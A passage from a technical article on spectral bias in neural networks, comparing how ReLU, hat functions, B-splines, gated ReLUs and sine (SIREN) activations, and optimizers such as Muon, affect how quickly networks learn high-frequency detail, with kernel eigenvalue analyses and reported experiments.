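Suppose the strongest direction carries 20% of the variance. According to the formula, a ReLU network in the kernel regime learns the quadratic pattern in that direction before any linear pattern whose direction carries less than 3.8% of the variance. For GELU the threshold is 4.3%. The order therefore depends mostly on the variances of the data, and replacing ReLU's kink with a smooth curve barely changes it.

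A kink also affects the formula's accuracy more when the data have few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues measure the effective number of dimensions with (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which equals the actual number when all the variances γᵢ are equal. As the effective number falls, the formula becomes less accurate for the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel, which have a sharp peak where two inputs coincide, but not for the smooth Gaussian kernel. The formula treats all inputs as having the same length. This is nearly true in high dimension, and deviations from it cause less error for a smooth kernel than for a peaked one.

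The order of learning also carried over to networks that learn features. When Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m, a large set of CIFAR-like images, the time to learn a pattern with eigenvalue λ was proportional to 1/√λ, instead of 1/λ as in the kernel regime. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) adopts a similar Hermite formula as a conjecture, for data whose variances follow a power law. It maps learning regimes by how uneven the variances are and how fast the target's coefficients decay.

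### Measurements that fit less well

Physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations, usually take only a few coordinates as input, so smoothness should matter a lot for them. *Spectral Analysis of Hard-Constraint PINNs* (2025) compares their initial NTK matrices under six activation functions. A measure that is sensitive to small changes in the eigenvalues ranged from 1.39 × 10⁹ for ReLU to 1.14 × 10¹⁰ for tanh, but the error bars were too large for the order to mean much. A second measure, which is lower when the matrix varies less between random initializations, separated the functions more clearly. It was −2.7 for ReLU and LeakyReLU and between −4.2 and −5.8 for SELU, ELU, tanh and the sigmoid. The paper counts SELU as smooth, but SELU's slope jumps at zero, as ReLU's does, so a kink alone can't explain the difference.

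Smoothing ReLU has a visible effect on networks trained on photographs. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in the width of the Gaussian used to blur ReLU. They measured how rapidly the gradient of the output with respect to the input varied from pixel to pixel. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), with ten random seeds each, the average frequency of this variation rose as the blurred function approached ReLU.

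This result does not establish that smoothness matters for photographs too, because the frequency rose steadily as the blur narrowed even though every blurred version has a smoothness order of ∞. Blurring also makes the activation function more nearly linear. When pre-activations have variance 1, a Gaussian blur of the same variance cuts the variance of ReLU's slope from 1/4 to 1/12. The width of the bend relative to the pre-activation scale could account for the whole trend.

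In a vision transformer that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained from scratch on Imagenette, the average frequency was lower with ReLU (0.239 × 10⁻⁴) than with GELU (0.248 × 10⁻⁴), the opposite of what their theory predicts. They suggest that a transformer's kernel may differ from the Laplace kernel they based the prediction on, and conclude that the architecture affected the frequency more than the activation function did.

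## ReLU and hat functions on an interval: the same kink, a different spectrum

The hat function is a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is zero everywhere else. Its slope jumps, as ReLU's does, so both have smoothness order s = 1. On an interval, a network of ReLUs and a network of hats can produce the same functions, yet they learn fine detail at very different speeds. The ReLU network's eigenvalues fall as k^−4, while the hat network's stay within a small constant factor of each other if the hats are narrow enough. Locality, not smoothness, can explain this difference, because a ReLU affects everything to one side of its corner, while a hat affects only a small part of the interval.

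### A broken line with fixed corners

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies*, worked out the ReLU case for a single input x between −1 and 1. Their network is

h(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ)

The n biases bᵢ are evenly spaced and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights aᵢ. The output is a broken line with a corner at each bᵢ. We can fix every input weight at 1 without loss of generality, because max(0, wx − b) equals w·max(0, x − b/w) for positive w, and a unit with a negative input weight differs from one with a positive weight only by a straight line.

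How fast gradient descent reduces the squared error depends on the Gram matrix, which measures the overlap between units:

Gᵢⱼ = ∫ max(0, x − bᵢ) · max(0, x − bⱼ) dx

As before, an error component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). When only the output weights train, the NTK, which compares inputs, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix, which compares units. Two ReLUs whose corners are a small distance δ apart have a correlation of 1 minus a term of order δ², so neighboring units are nearly interchangeable. The network has to build fine detail from the small differences between them.

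For large n, the leading eigenvalues of G approach n/2 times those of the kernel

G(x, y) = ∫ max(0, z − x) · max(0, z − y) dz, with z running from −1 to 1

An eigenfunction φ of this kernel satisfies ∫ G(x, y)φ(y) dy = μφ(x). The second derivative of a ReLU is a spike at its corner. Differentiating G twice in x therefore replaces the first ReLU with a spike at z = x, which leaves max(0, x − y). Two more derivatives turn this ReLU into a spike at y = x. After four derivatives, the left side of the eigenvalue equation is just φ(x), so

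φ'''' = φ/μ

The solutions are combinations of sin wx, cos wx, sinh wx and cosh wx, with μ = 1/w⁴. The conditions at the ends of the interval determine the possible values of w. At x = 1, φ and φ′ must vanish, because a ReLU that starts at the right end is zero on the whole interval. At x = −1, φ″ and φ‴ must vanish. The same equation and end conditions describe a vibrating beam clamped at one end and free at the other. The known solution gives w₁ ≈ 0.938 and wₖ ≈ (k − ½)π/2 for k ≥ 2. The eigenvalues therefore fall as k^−4. Zhang and colleagues proved that the eigenfunctions approach sine waves as k grows.

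This is the rate that the sphere results give for the output weights of a ReLU network when d = 1. The first eigenvalue is larger than the power law suggests, so the k-th pattern after the first takes more than k⁴ times as long to learn as the first. The second takes 39 times as long instead of 16, and the tenth takes about 64,000 times as long instead of 10,000.

Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, proved the same decay for a version that also trains a straight-line term. They point out that in the limit of infinitely many corners, the output weights that reproduce a function f are its second derivative, f″. To produce a wave of frequency w, the weights must therefore be w² times as large as the wave, and their contributions mostly cancel. The square of this factor is the w⁴ in the eigenvalue. After t steps of gradient descent,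 the network has learned frequencies up to order t^(1/4).

### How many patterns survive rounding

Computers store numbers to a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷ (single precision) or 10⁻¹⁶ (double precision). To fit a pattern, a least-squares solver divides by its eigenvalue, which magnifies any rounding error. Solvers therefore discard patterns whose eigenvalue is too small compared with the largest one. If the cutoff equals the precision, this many patterns remain:

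| Relative precision | Eigenvalues k^−4 | Exact ReLU eigenvalues | Eigenvalues e^−k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 56 | 34 | 16 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10,000 | about 5,970 | 37 |

Going from single to double precision multiplies the count by almost 180 under the power law, but adds only 21 patterns under exponential decay.

Once the network is wide enough to represent these patterns, adding units does not raise the count. Doubling n roughly doubles every existing eigenvalue and leaves their ratios unchanged. The wider network can also represent finer patterns, but their eigenvalues are even smaller, so they fall below the cutoff.

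Common software such as MATLAB also raises the cutoff in proportion to the size of the matrix, because rounding errors accumulate. Under that rule, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a ReLU network can use about 24 patterns in single precision and 1,351 in double precision. For inputs in d dimensions, the eigenvalue at frequency k falls as k^−(d+3), so the number of patterns in each direction drops to 10 in single precision and 172 in double for d = 2, and to 2 and 5 for d = 10. The total still grows with dimension, since five patterns in each of ten directions make several million combinations.

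In one test, they used least squares to fit arctan(25x), which climbs steeply in the middle of the interval. In single precision, increasing the number of corners from 100 to 1,000 did not improve the ReLU network's fit, and its mean squared error went from 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. With hat functions on the same grids, the error fell from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In double precision, the ReLU network with 1,000 corners matched the hat functions. Placing more corners where the curve is steep reduced the ReLU network's error in single precision, but with 1,000 corners the error was still about 100,000 times that of the hat functions.

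A second test checks the eigenvalues more strictly. The targets were f(x) = cos 6πx − sin 2πx and two compressed copies, f(3x) and f(9x). The network had 2,000 ReLUs, and the researchers set the cutoff by hand. The table gives the mean squared errors and the number of patterns whose exact eigenvalues are above each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Patterns kept | f(x) | f(3x) | f(9x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
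| 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 0.0009 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 106 | 0.0000015 | 0.00002 | 0.47 |

The two waves in f lie near patterns 4 and 12, those in f(3x) near 12 and 36, and those in f(9x) near 36 and 108. Missing one wave gives an error of about 0.5, and missing both gives about 1. The counts therefore predict which waves the network recovers in all nine cases. In the last case, the network misses the faster wave by only about two patterns. With hat functions, the error stayed below 4 × 10⁻⁶ for all three targets at every cutoff.

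Letting the corners move may not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the corners start evenly spaced and the output weights stay bounded, halving the error in pattern k takes at least on the order of k steps. For very wide networks whose output weights vary little from one corner to the next, the bound rises to k² steps, the same power as in the NTK's law on the circle. With fixed corners it is k⁴. Actual training can be slower than these lower bounds.

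### The same functions from hats

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* compares the ReLU network with one built from hats. As a function of the pre-activation p, the hat is

hat(p) = max(0, p) − 2·max(0, p − 1) + max(0, p − 2)

so each hat is a combination of three ReLUs. Evenly spaced hats as wide as two grid cells can produce every broken line with corners on the grid, just as ReLUs can. But their weights play different roles. The weight of a hat sets the height of the curve at one grid point. The weight of a ReLU sets the change in slope at a corner, and adjusting it moves the whole curve to the right of that corner.

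With grid spacing h, the Gram matrix of the hats has 2h/3 on the diagonal, h/6 next to it, and zeros elsewhere, because only neighboring hats overlap. A pattern of weights whose phase advances by θ from one hat to the next has eigenvalue h(2 + cos θ)/3. The eigenvalue is h for a constant pattern and h/3 for one that alternates in sign. The last hat extends past the end of the interval, which can lower the smallest eigenvalue, but not below h/6. The slowest pattern therefore takes at most six times as long to learn as the fastest, however many hats there are.

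For ReLUs, the same ratio grows as n⁴. Converting ReLUs to hats means taking second differences of neighboring units, which shrinks a smooth pattern by a factor of up to about n² compared with an alternating one. Each entry of the Gram matrix involves two units, so the factor enters twice. (The paper's formula for the individual ReLU eigenvalues, n⁴/j⁴ counted from the smallest up, is right only at the two ends of the list. Its proof gives k^−4 counted from the largest down.)

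### Three waves and an unequal start

The paper's first experiment used the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x between −π and π, on which Xu and colleagues had tested tanh. Each network had one hidden layer of 8,000 units and was trained on 201 evenly spaced points with the Adam optimizer. Training adjusted all the parameters, so the corners could move. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the waves in order of frequency, but the hat network did not.

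All three networks had the same learning rate, but the initial parameters had a standard deviation of 0.1 for tanh and ReLU and 0.8 for the hat. This difference seriously complicates the comparison, because the hat is identical to ReLU for pre-activations below 1. At a scale of 0.1, the pre-activations on this interval have a standard deviation of at most 0.33, and even at the ends of the interval only about one in a thousand exceeds 1. A hat network with ReLU's initial scale would therefore have started out nearly identical to a ReLU network, and it needed the larger weights for the hats to act as bumps.

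The larger scale would not have helped ReLU in the kernel regime, because multiplying all the parameters by one factor multiplies all the eigenvalues equally. It could well have helped tanh, which is almost a straight line over most of its inputs at a scale of 0.1. The paper includes no tanh network at 0.8, although a sine network at that scale did show the bias. The comparison of hat with ReLU is therefore more convincing than that of hat with tanh.

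The theorem about hats does not cover this experiment either, because it requires hats that match the grid. Much wider hats were enough for this target. A typical one rose from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 1.25, which is 40 times the spacing of the data and about one wavelength of sin 5x.

Further runs make it less likely that the result was an accident. The outcome was the same with plain stochastic gradient descent as with Adam, and with networks of 3,000 units. In a smaller test with 128 units and equal learning rates, a network with hats compressed tenfold also learned frequencies 1, 3 and 5 without the bias that ReLU showed. On a sum of ten waves like the one Rahaman and colleagues used, a six-layer hat network reached a loss of 10⁻²² after 800 epochs, while the ReLU network was still at about 10⁻³ after 80,000. The hat networks again started with larger weights, though their learning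 rates were 10 to 100 times smaller. But in a two-dimensional test, the hat network's learning rate was 15 times that of the ReLU network, and its hats were compressed a hundredfold.

The bias of the ReLU network grew stronger as its width increased from 500 to 8,000 units. The n⁴ law does not explain this, because it concerns the ratio between the smoothest pattern and the finest one the network can produce. The ratio between two given frequencies, such as 1 and 5, hardly depends on n. The narrower networks may have adapted their features more during training.

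The hat network also learned high frequencies faster on high-dimensional data. The researchers trained networks to distinguish two handwritten digits using 2,000 MNIST images, added high-frequency noise to the labels, and measured frequency with the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel. The hat network had fitted every component by iteration 200, while the ReLU network took much longer to fit the high frequencies. Those frequencies were mostly noise, so learning high frequencies faster is not always an advantage.

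### Separating locality from smoothness

In the model with fixed corners, one can vary smoothness and locality independently. The global units are the rectified powers max(0, x)^s. Combining s + 2 neighboring copies of this unit gives a B-spline of degree s, a bump that covers s + 1 grid cells. Degree 0 gives a box, and degree 1 gives the hat. Each B-spline has the same smoothness order as the units it combines.

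The table below compares the largest eigenvalue with the smallest for 1,000 grid points. The global column follows from the k^−(2s+2) decay that Zhang and colleagues derive for rectified powers in one dimension. It omits constant factors. The local column comes from the overlaps between B-splines and leaves out the effects of the ends of the interval.

| Smoothness order s | Global: max(0, x)^s | Local: B-spline of degree s |
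|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 10¹² | 3 |
| 2 | 10¹⁸ | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | 18.5 |

Smoothness slows the learning of the finest patterns in both columns. But the ratio stays the same for local units as the grid gets finer, while it keeps growing for global units. A cubic B-spline does far better than a ReLU, even though its first and second derivatives are continuous and the ReLU has a sharp corner.

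Locality has this effect only if the bumps are narrow enough. Macià and Nakamura analyzed the activation function exp(−|x|), which has a kink at zero and decays quickly on both sides. With this activation, the network learns frequency ξ at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + (2πξ)²)². This rate is nearly constant at low frequencies but falls as ξ^−4 above roughly ξ = 0.16, so after t steps the network has again learned frequencies only up to order t^(1/4). Making the bump ten times narrower moves the crossover to a frequency ten times higher. A hat of fixed width also has a k^−4 tail. Hats that match the grid avoid it because the grid cannot represent frequencies high enough to reach the tail.

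Narrow bumps require large input weights, so locality is closely related to the pre-activation scale. Zhang and colleagues tested several activation functions on a peak about 0.03 wide, using 512 units. With input weights between −1 and 1, ReLU gave the best fit. When they widened the range to ±256 or ±512, tanh and its derivative, which is an analytic bump, also fitted the peak well. At ±768 the fits got worse because the units were too narrow for 512 of them to cover the interval. Larger input weights don't improve the fit for ReLU, since the output weights can compensate for any change of scale.

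The number of narrow bumps needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the region's dimension, so placing them at fixed positions is a practical remedy only for inputs with few dimensions.

### Splines and gated ReLUs

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) use local functions. A KAN places a trainable function of one variable on each connection, built from B-splines (usually cubic) on a grid, whereas an ordinary network applies a fixed activation function in each unit. *Singularity Formation* (Wang, 2026) compared the two on sums of waves whose amplitudes were either equal or rose with frequency. The ordinary networks showed strong spectral bias under various settings and the KANs did not, even though the ordinary networks trained for ten times as many steps.

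Cubic splines are smoother than ReLU, so we would have expected the opposite from smoothness alone. But KANs, unlike ordinary networks, also have trainable activation functions, so this is weaker evidence for locality than the comparison of hats and ReLUs. The KANs tended to overfit random functions of several variables, and ten times as much data helped.

A more direct test keeps the ReLUs but makes them local. Dolean (2026), in *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, divided an interval into overlapping hat-shaped windows and multiplied each ReLU by one of them. The product still has a kink, so its smoothness order is still 1, but it is zero outside its window. With one ReLU per window, the learning rates of all the waves that the windows can resolve differ by a factor of at most 15/7, or about 2.1, for any number of windows. Putting more ReLUs into each window partly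 brings back the spread in learning rates, because the ReLUs overlap as they do in an ordinary network. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is about 34 with one ReLU per window, 190 with two and 9,400 with four. Dolean therefore recommends adding windows rather than putting more ReLUs in each one.

The main experiment trained two networks of 64 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves with equal amplitudes. Only the output weights were trained, using plain gradient descent because Adam would distort the learning speeds that the experiment was meant to measure. The time to reach 90% of the final amplitude varied across the ten waves by a factor of 190,000 in the ordinary ReLU network and 4.5 in the gated one. For five different targets, this factor ranged from 6 to 5.8 million in the ordinary network and from 2.8 to 6.6 in the gated one.

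The ordinary network also learned only 58% of the fastest wave's amplitude. The small eigenvalues are a more likely cause than the lack of approximation power that Dolean suggests, because a broken line with 64 evenly spaced corners can reproduce more than 99% of that wave.

The advantage persisted when all the parameters were trained. The gated network learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps, while the ordinary network learned only the lowest-frequency one in the time available. No theorem covers this case, because the Gram matrix changes as the corners move.

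How fast a network learns each frequency also depends on the loss function. When a network solves a differential equation such as Poisson's, the loss can involve the derivative of its output, and differentiating a wave of frequency q multiplies its squared size by q². Gated units, which otherwise learn all frequencies at nearly the same rate, then learn the lowest frequency slowest. In Dolean's Poisson experiment, learning times varied by a factor of 11 in the gated network, with the lowest frequency last, and by a factor of 2.2 in the ordinary one. Rescaling the gradient steps with a matrix built from the overlaps between windows reduced the gated network's factor to 4.4.

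## Sine activations: perfectly smooth, yet quick to learn fine detail

Sine networks reproduce photographs, sounds and solutions of differential equations in detail that ReLU and tanh networks learn only slowly. They do this even though sine is smoother than tanh or GELU, and this smoothness should make a wide network especially slow to learn fine detail. Sine has no poles in the complex plane, unlike tanh, and it grows much more slowly than GELU along the imaginary axis. Sine networks learn fine detail quickly mainly because a factor, ω, multiplies their pre-activations. This factor determines the frequency at which the eigenvalues start to fall, and the smoothness of sine matters only above that frequency.

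### SIREN

An implicit neural representation stores a single signal in a network's weights. For a photograph, the network takes a pixel's two coordinates as input and returns its color, and it trains only on that picture's pixels. Such inputs rarely have more than three dimensions, so smoothness should matter a great deal.

Sitzmann and colleagues made sine popular for this task in 2020 with a design called SIREN. Each layer computes sin(ω(Wx + b)), where ω is usually 30. The first layer's initial weights are drawn uniformly from between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. In later layers the range is ±√(6/n)/ω, which cancels the factor ω and keeps the signals at a steady size. A uniform distribution on ±c has variance c²/3, so each of these weights has variance 2/n once multiplied by ω. The square of a sine averages about 1/2, so the weighted sum of n units has variance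 n · (2/n) · (1/2) = 1 at every depth. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review, describes SIREN as a joint design of activation function and initialization.

At the start of training, ω therefore affects the output only through the first layer. In later layers it acts like a higher learning rate, because changing a weight changes the pre-activation by ω times as much. In *Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth*, de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022) removed ω from the later layers and drew the weights from normal distributions. They compared this simplified network's results with SIREN's published results and with their own reproduction of them. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels makes the mean squared error ten times smaller.

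| Task | SIREN, published | SIREN, reproduced | Simplified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | about 49 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Photograph, from its gradient | 32.9 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| Photograph, from its second derivatives | 15.0 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Video of a cat | 29.9 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| Video of bikes | 32.9 | 33.8 | 37.4 |

A ratio of 49 decibels means a typical error of about 0.35% of the full brightness range. The simplified network beat the reproduced SIREN in nine of ten tests, but the reproduction's results differed from the published ones by up to 6 decibels, so a small lead is weak evidence that one network is better.

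In the second and third rows, the network trained only on derivatives of the picture. Sine suits this task because its derivative is a shifted sine, so the derivative of a sine network is also a sine network. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at its corners, so it can't match the second derivatives of a picture.

### The kernel of a sine layer

Consider one hidden layer of units sin(ω w·x + b), where the weights w are standard normal and the phases b are spread evenly over a full cycle. The product of a unit's outputs at two inputs follows from the identity

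sin A · sin B = ½cos(A − B) − ½cos(A + B)

The phase b cancels in A − B but appears twice in A + B, so the second term averages to zero. For a standard normal Z, the average of cos(tZ) is exp(−t²/2). Averaging the first term over w therefore gives

K(x, x′) = ½ exp(−ω²‖x − x′‖²/2)

This is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/ω. Training the hidden layer as well multiplies it by ω²x·x′ + 2, which varies slowly and hardly affects the high frequencies when ω is large. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter use normally distributed biases inside the factor ω, which adds a second exponential that is negligible for ω above 2. (Their published formula also contains the term ω²(x·x′ + 1), which does not appear in a direct calculation. It affects only constant and linear patterns.)

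For inputs on a line, the Fourier transform of K is proportional to exp(−k²/(2ω²)). This is also the distribution of the units' frequencies, ωw. Each sine unit contains a single frequency, so the eigenvalue at frequency k depends on how many units start near k. A ReLU or tanh unit contains a range of frequencies, with a tail that depends on its smoothness. Raising the pre-activation scale makes GELU approach ReLU and tanh approach a step function, and their eigenvalues then fall as a power law. Sine doesn't approach any fixed shape, so its spectrum stays nearly flat up to a frequency of about ω.

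So the tail of the spectrum depends on the distribution of the weights. With SIREN's uniform weights between −c and c, the average of the cosine on a line is sin(cωΔ)/(cωΔ), where Δ is the distance between the inputs. The Fourier transform of this function is constant up to frequency cω and zero beyond it. Weights from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, give exp(−ωΔ), the Laplace kernel. An analytic activation function can therefore produce the same power-law decay as ReLU if enough units start with very large weights. The theorems about smoothness exclude this case because they assume Gaussian weights.

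### A small factor and a large one

On the unit circle, ‖x − x′‖² equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and x′. The eigenvalue of K at degree k is therefore proportional to Iₖ(ω²), where Iₖ is a modified Bessel function. The eigenvalues follow the bell curve exp(−k²/(2ω²)) while k is well below ω². When k is far above ω², they fall roughly as (ω²/2)ᵏ/k!, faster than GELU's eigenvalues, which shrink by a constant factor per degree.

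The table shows how many times longer each frequency takes to learn than frequency 1. The sine columns use the NTK with all parameters trained, and the ReLU column uses the exact eigenvalues given earlier for a network with biases.

| Frequency k | Sine, ω = 1 | Sine, ω = 30 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 950 | 1.01 | 56 |
| 10 | 5.5 × 10⁸ | 1.06 | 217 |
| 30 | 10⁴⁰ | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁸⁶ | 260 | 22,000 |
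| 200 | 10⁴³³ | 4 × 10⁹ | 89,000 |

With ω = 1, the sine network can't learn frequency 10 in any practical amount of training, as its smoothness suggests. With ω = 30, it learns frequency 10 almost as quickly as frequency 1. It learns more slowly than ReLU only above a frequency of about 140, where the bell curve drops below the power law.

### When every unit has the same frequency

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* points out that sine seems to fail in the model of the previous section, where every input weight is fixed at 1. For any bias t,

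sin(x + t) = cos t · sin x + sin t · cos x

so every unit is a mixture of the same two waves. A million such units can produce only a wave of frequency 1, and all but two eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are zero. The paper concludes that SIREN's success needs a new explanation.

The degeneracy disappears once the units have different frequencies, but the network still needs enough units with high ones. This can explain why the same paper's sine network, whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, showed a spectral bias on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. Only one or two of its 8,000 units would start with a frequency above 3, and almost certainly none above 5. According to the bell curve, frequency 5 should take e^18.75, or about 140 million, times as long to learn as frequency 1. Multiplying the input weights by 10 would reduce this ratio to 1.2. The experiment is compatible with SIREN's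 results because the two networks use very different frequency factors.

### How far the kernel explains trained networks

De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter tested the role of ω on a 512 by 512 pixel image made of two waves, cos(128πx) + cos(32πy). Both x and y run from −1 to 1, so the waves have 128 and 32 cycles across the image. For each ω, the final loss settled near one of three levels, corresponding to learning neither wave, only the slow one, or both. The network began to learn the slow wave efficiently at ω of about 4 and the fast one at about 16. The threshold therefore grew in proportion to the frequency, as the kernel predicts.

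The thresholds are far from the kernel's prediction. This network's first-layer weights have a standard deviation of 1, so at ω = 16 its units' initial frequencies have a standard deviation of 16 radians per unit length. The fast wave's frequency is 128π, or about 402, which is 25 standard deviations away. A network with one hidden layer in the kernel regime could never learn it.

Depth and changes in the weights can both supply the missing frequencies. A sine of a sine, such as sin(a·sin x), contains the frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, so later layers can produce higher frequencies than the first. The first-layer weights also grew during training when ω was small, which has the same effect as raising ω. In some networks, the loss dropped from one level to the next partway through training, which could not happen with a fixed filter. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal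 Neural network* (2025) notes that earlier work on the NTK had not fully explained the effect of depth or dealt with vanishing or exploding gradients.

As a rule of thumb, De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter set ω to about one eighth of the highest frequency in the signal, counted in cycles across the image. A picture 512 pixels wide can contain up to 256 cycles, which gives ω = 32, close to SIREN's usual 30. A much larger ω makes the network overfit, because it can then fill the gaps between training points with fast waves that are not in the signal.

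### Fitting a function and solving an equation

He, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance*, compared ReLU, tanh and sine on the target sin 2πx + sin 5πx + sin 9πx between −1 and 1. They used 2,000 sample points and the Adam optimizer, and examined the first 2,000 training steps. With PyTorch's default initial weights, networks of width 50 learned the low frequencies first with all three activations, and tanh and sine did worse than ReLU. The kernel predicts this, because the default initial weights for a single input lie between −1 and 1, while the target's waves have angular frequencies of 6.3, 15.7 and 28.3.

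He and colleagues then multiplied the first layer's weights by a factor proportional to its width. Sine now learned all three waves at nearly the same rate and gave the smallest error. Scaling has no such effect on ReLU. They also varied the depth, using networks of width 100 with one, three or five hidden layers.

| Activation function | First-layer weights | One hidden layer | Three or five hidden layers |
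|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | default | strong bias toward low frequencies | errors of about 10⁻² |
| tanh | enlarged | errors of about 10⁻² | errors of about 10⁻³ |
| Sine | enlarged | little bias | errors of 10⁻⁴ or less in the best case |

Deeper networks were trained with lower learning rates, so these comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of depth. But the change in the ranking at width 50 came from the weight scale alone.

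Like that of gated ReLUs, sine's advantage became a disadvantage when a network had to solve a differential equation. For Poisson's equation, a physics-informed network minimizes the squared error in the second derivative of its output, which weights the output's squared error at frequency k by k⁴.

He and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on the same multiscale target in two forms, as a function to fit and as the solution of a Poisson equation. They replaced ReLU with its cube, max(0, x)³, because ReLU has no usable second derivative. The table gives the error after 2,000 steps, relative to the size of the solution.

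| Task | Cubed ReLU | Sine, enlarged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the function | 0.600 | 0.069 |
| Solve the equation | 0.185 | 1.83 |

The sine network's error was above 1, which is the error an output of zero everywhere would have. The network had little bias toward low frequencies to offset the factor k⁴, and it learned the low-frequency parts of the solution last. For cubed ReLU, the bias and the factor k⁴ nearly canceled. In the kernel regime on the circle, the eigenvalues for cubed ReLU fall as k⁻⁶, and multiplying by k⁴ leaves k⁻², a bias toward low frequencies. The trained networks had a mild bias toward high frequencies instead, so the kernel's power law does not fully account for their behavior.

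These errors were measured early in training and do not show which network would eventually be more accurate. The loss can also keep falling while the error in the solution stalls or grows, because the two give different weight to each frequency. He and colleagues correct this by integrating the equation's error against a Green's function, which undoes the equation's two derivatives. For a unit disk or ball, they proved that integrating only over a neighborhood of each point, which needs less computation, still undoes at least nearly one derivative. With this correction, they recommend sine with enlarged weights for differential equations too.

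### Changing the optimizer instead

In *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of ReLU's difficulty with fine detail comes from the optimizer. They measure a matrix's stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A low stable rank means a few directions dominate. The gradient for a layer's weights can only point in directions that the layer's inputs span, and the first layer of an image network has only two inputs. McGinnis and colleagues found that the stable rank of the hidden layers collapses when a ReLU network trains with Adam.

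Muon, a recent optimizer, counteracts this collapse. If an update to a weight matrix is PΣQᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, Muon replaces it with approximately PQᵀ, so weak directions receive steps about as large as the dominant ones. McGinnis and colleagues used Muon for the hidden layers and Adam for the remaining parameters. Their tests used 24 photographs, a chest scan reconstructed from 100 X-ray projections, and six seconds of a Bach cello suite. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (peak ratios for the images), first with Adam and then with Muon.

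| Network | Photographs | Scan | Cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22.8 → 30.0 | 25.9 → 32.9 | 0.02 → 0.14 |
| ReLU with Fourier features | 31.2 → 40.3 | 28.6 → 33.3 | 8.9 → 21.4 |
| Gaussian | 35.3 → 40.8 | 26.0 → 27.4 | 8.8 → 12.9 |
| SIREN | 39.3 → 41.4 | 30.6 → 33.7 | 37.9 → 47.5 |

Fourier features are sines and cosines of the coordinates at random frequencies, which replace the raw coordinates as the network's input.

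Muon reduced SIREN's lead over plain ReLU from 4.7 to 0.8 decibels on the scan, and ReLU with Muon beat SIREN with Adam. On the photographs, the lead fell only from 16.5 to 11.4 decibels, so SIREN's mean squared error was still 14 times smaller. Adding Fourier features to ReLU reduced the lead to about 1 decibel. Plain ReLU failed on the cello recording with either optimizer, although with Muon it could learn a 200-millisecond clip. McGinnis and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity.

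Batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, kept the stable rank higher than any other method tested but improved the picture only slightly, so a high rank is not enough by itself. It may be more a symptom of good training than its cause. Either way, the comparison of optimizers shows that the activation function alone does not determine how much detail a network learns in a given time.

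The Gaussian results also bear on whether networks need a periodic activation function to represent fine detail, a question in *Implicit Neural Representations*. A Gaussian is analytic and, like the hat function, local. It is not periodic, but it did far better than ReLU on the photographs with both optimizers. SIREN was far ahead on the cello recording, but with Adam, the Gaussian network matched SIREN once it had Fourier features.

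### When the target is smooth

Learning high frequencies quickly can be a disadvantage when the training data are incomplete. McGinnis and colleagues trained networks to enlarge one photograph fourfold, so most of the fine detail was missing from the training data. The Muon optimizer hardly changed SIREN's result (26.4 decibels), but it improved ReLU with Fourier features from 25.8 to 26.8 decibels. McGinnis and colleagues suggest that ReLU's bias toward low frequencies helped it avoid false detail.

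Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, studied a problem in which almost all the information is missing. Conformal field theories describe, among other things, materials at a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetization. Correlation functions in these theories measure how quantities at different points vary together. For four points on a line, the function G depends on a single number z between 0 and 1 and satisfies the symmetry

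G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z)

where Δ is a known constant of the theory. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks to satisfy this equation, with two additional pieces of information: how the unknown part of G behaves near z = 0, and its value at one point.

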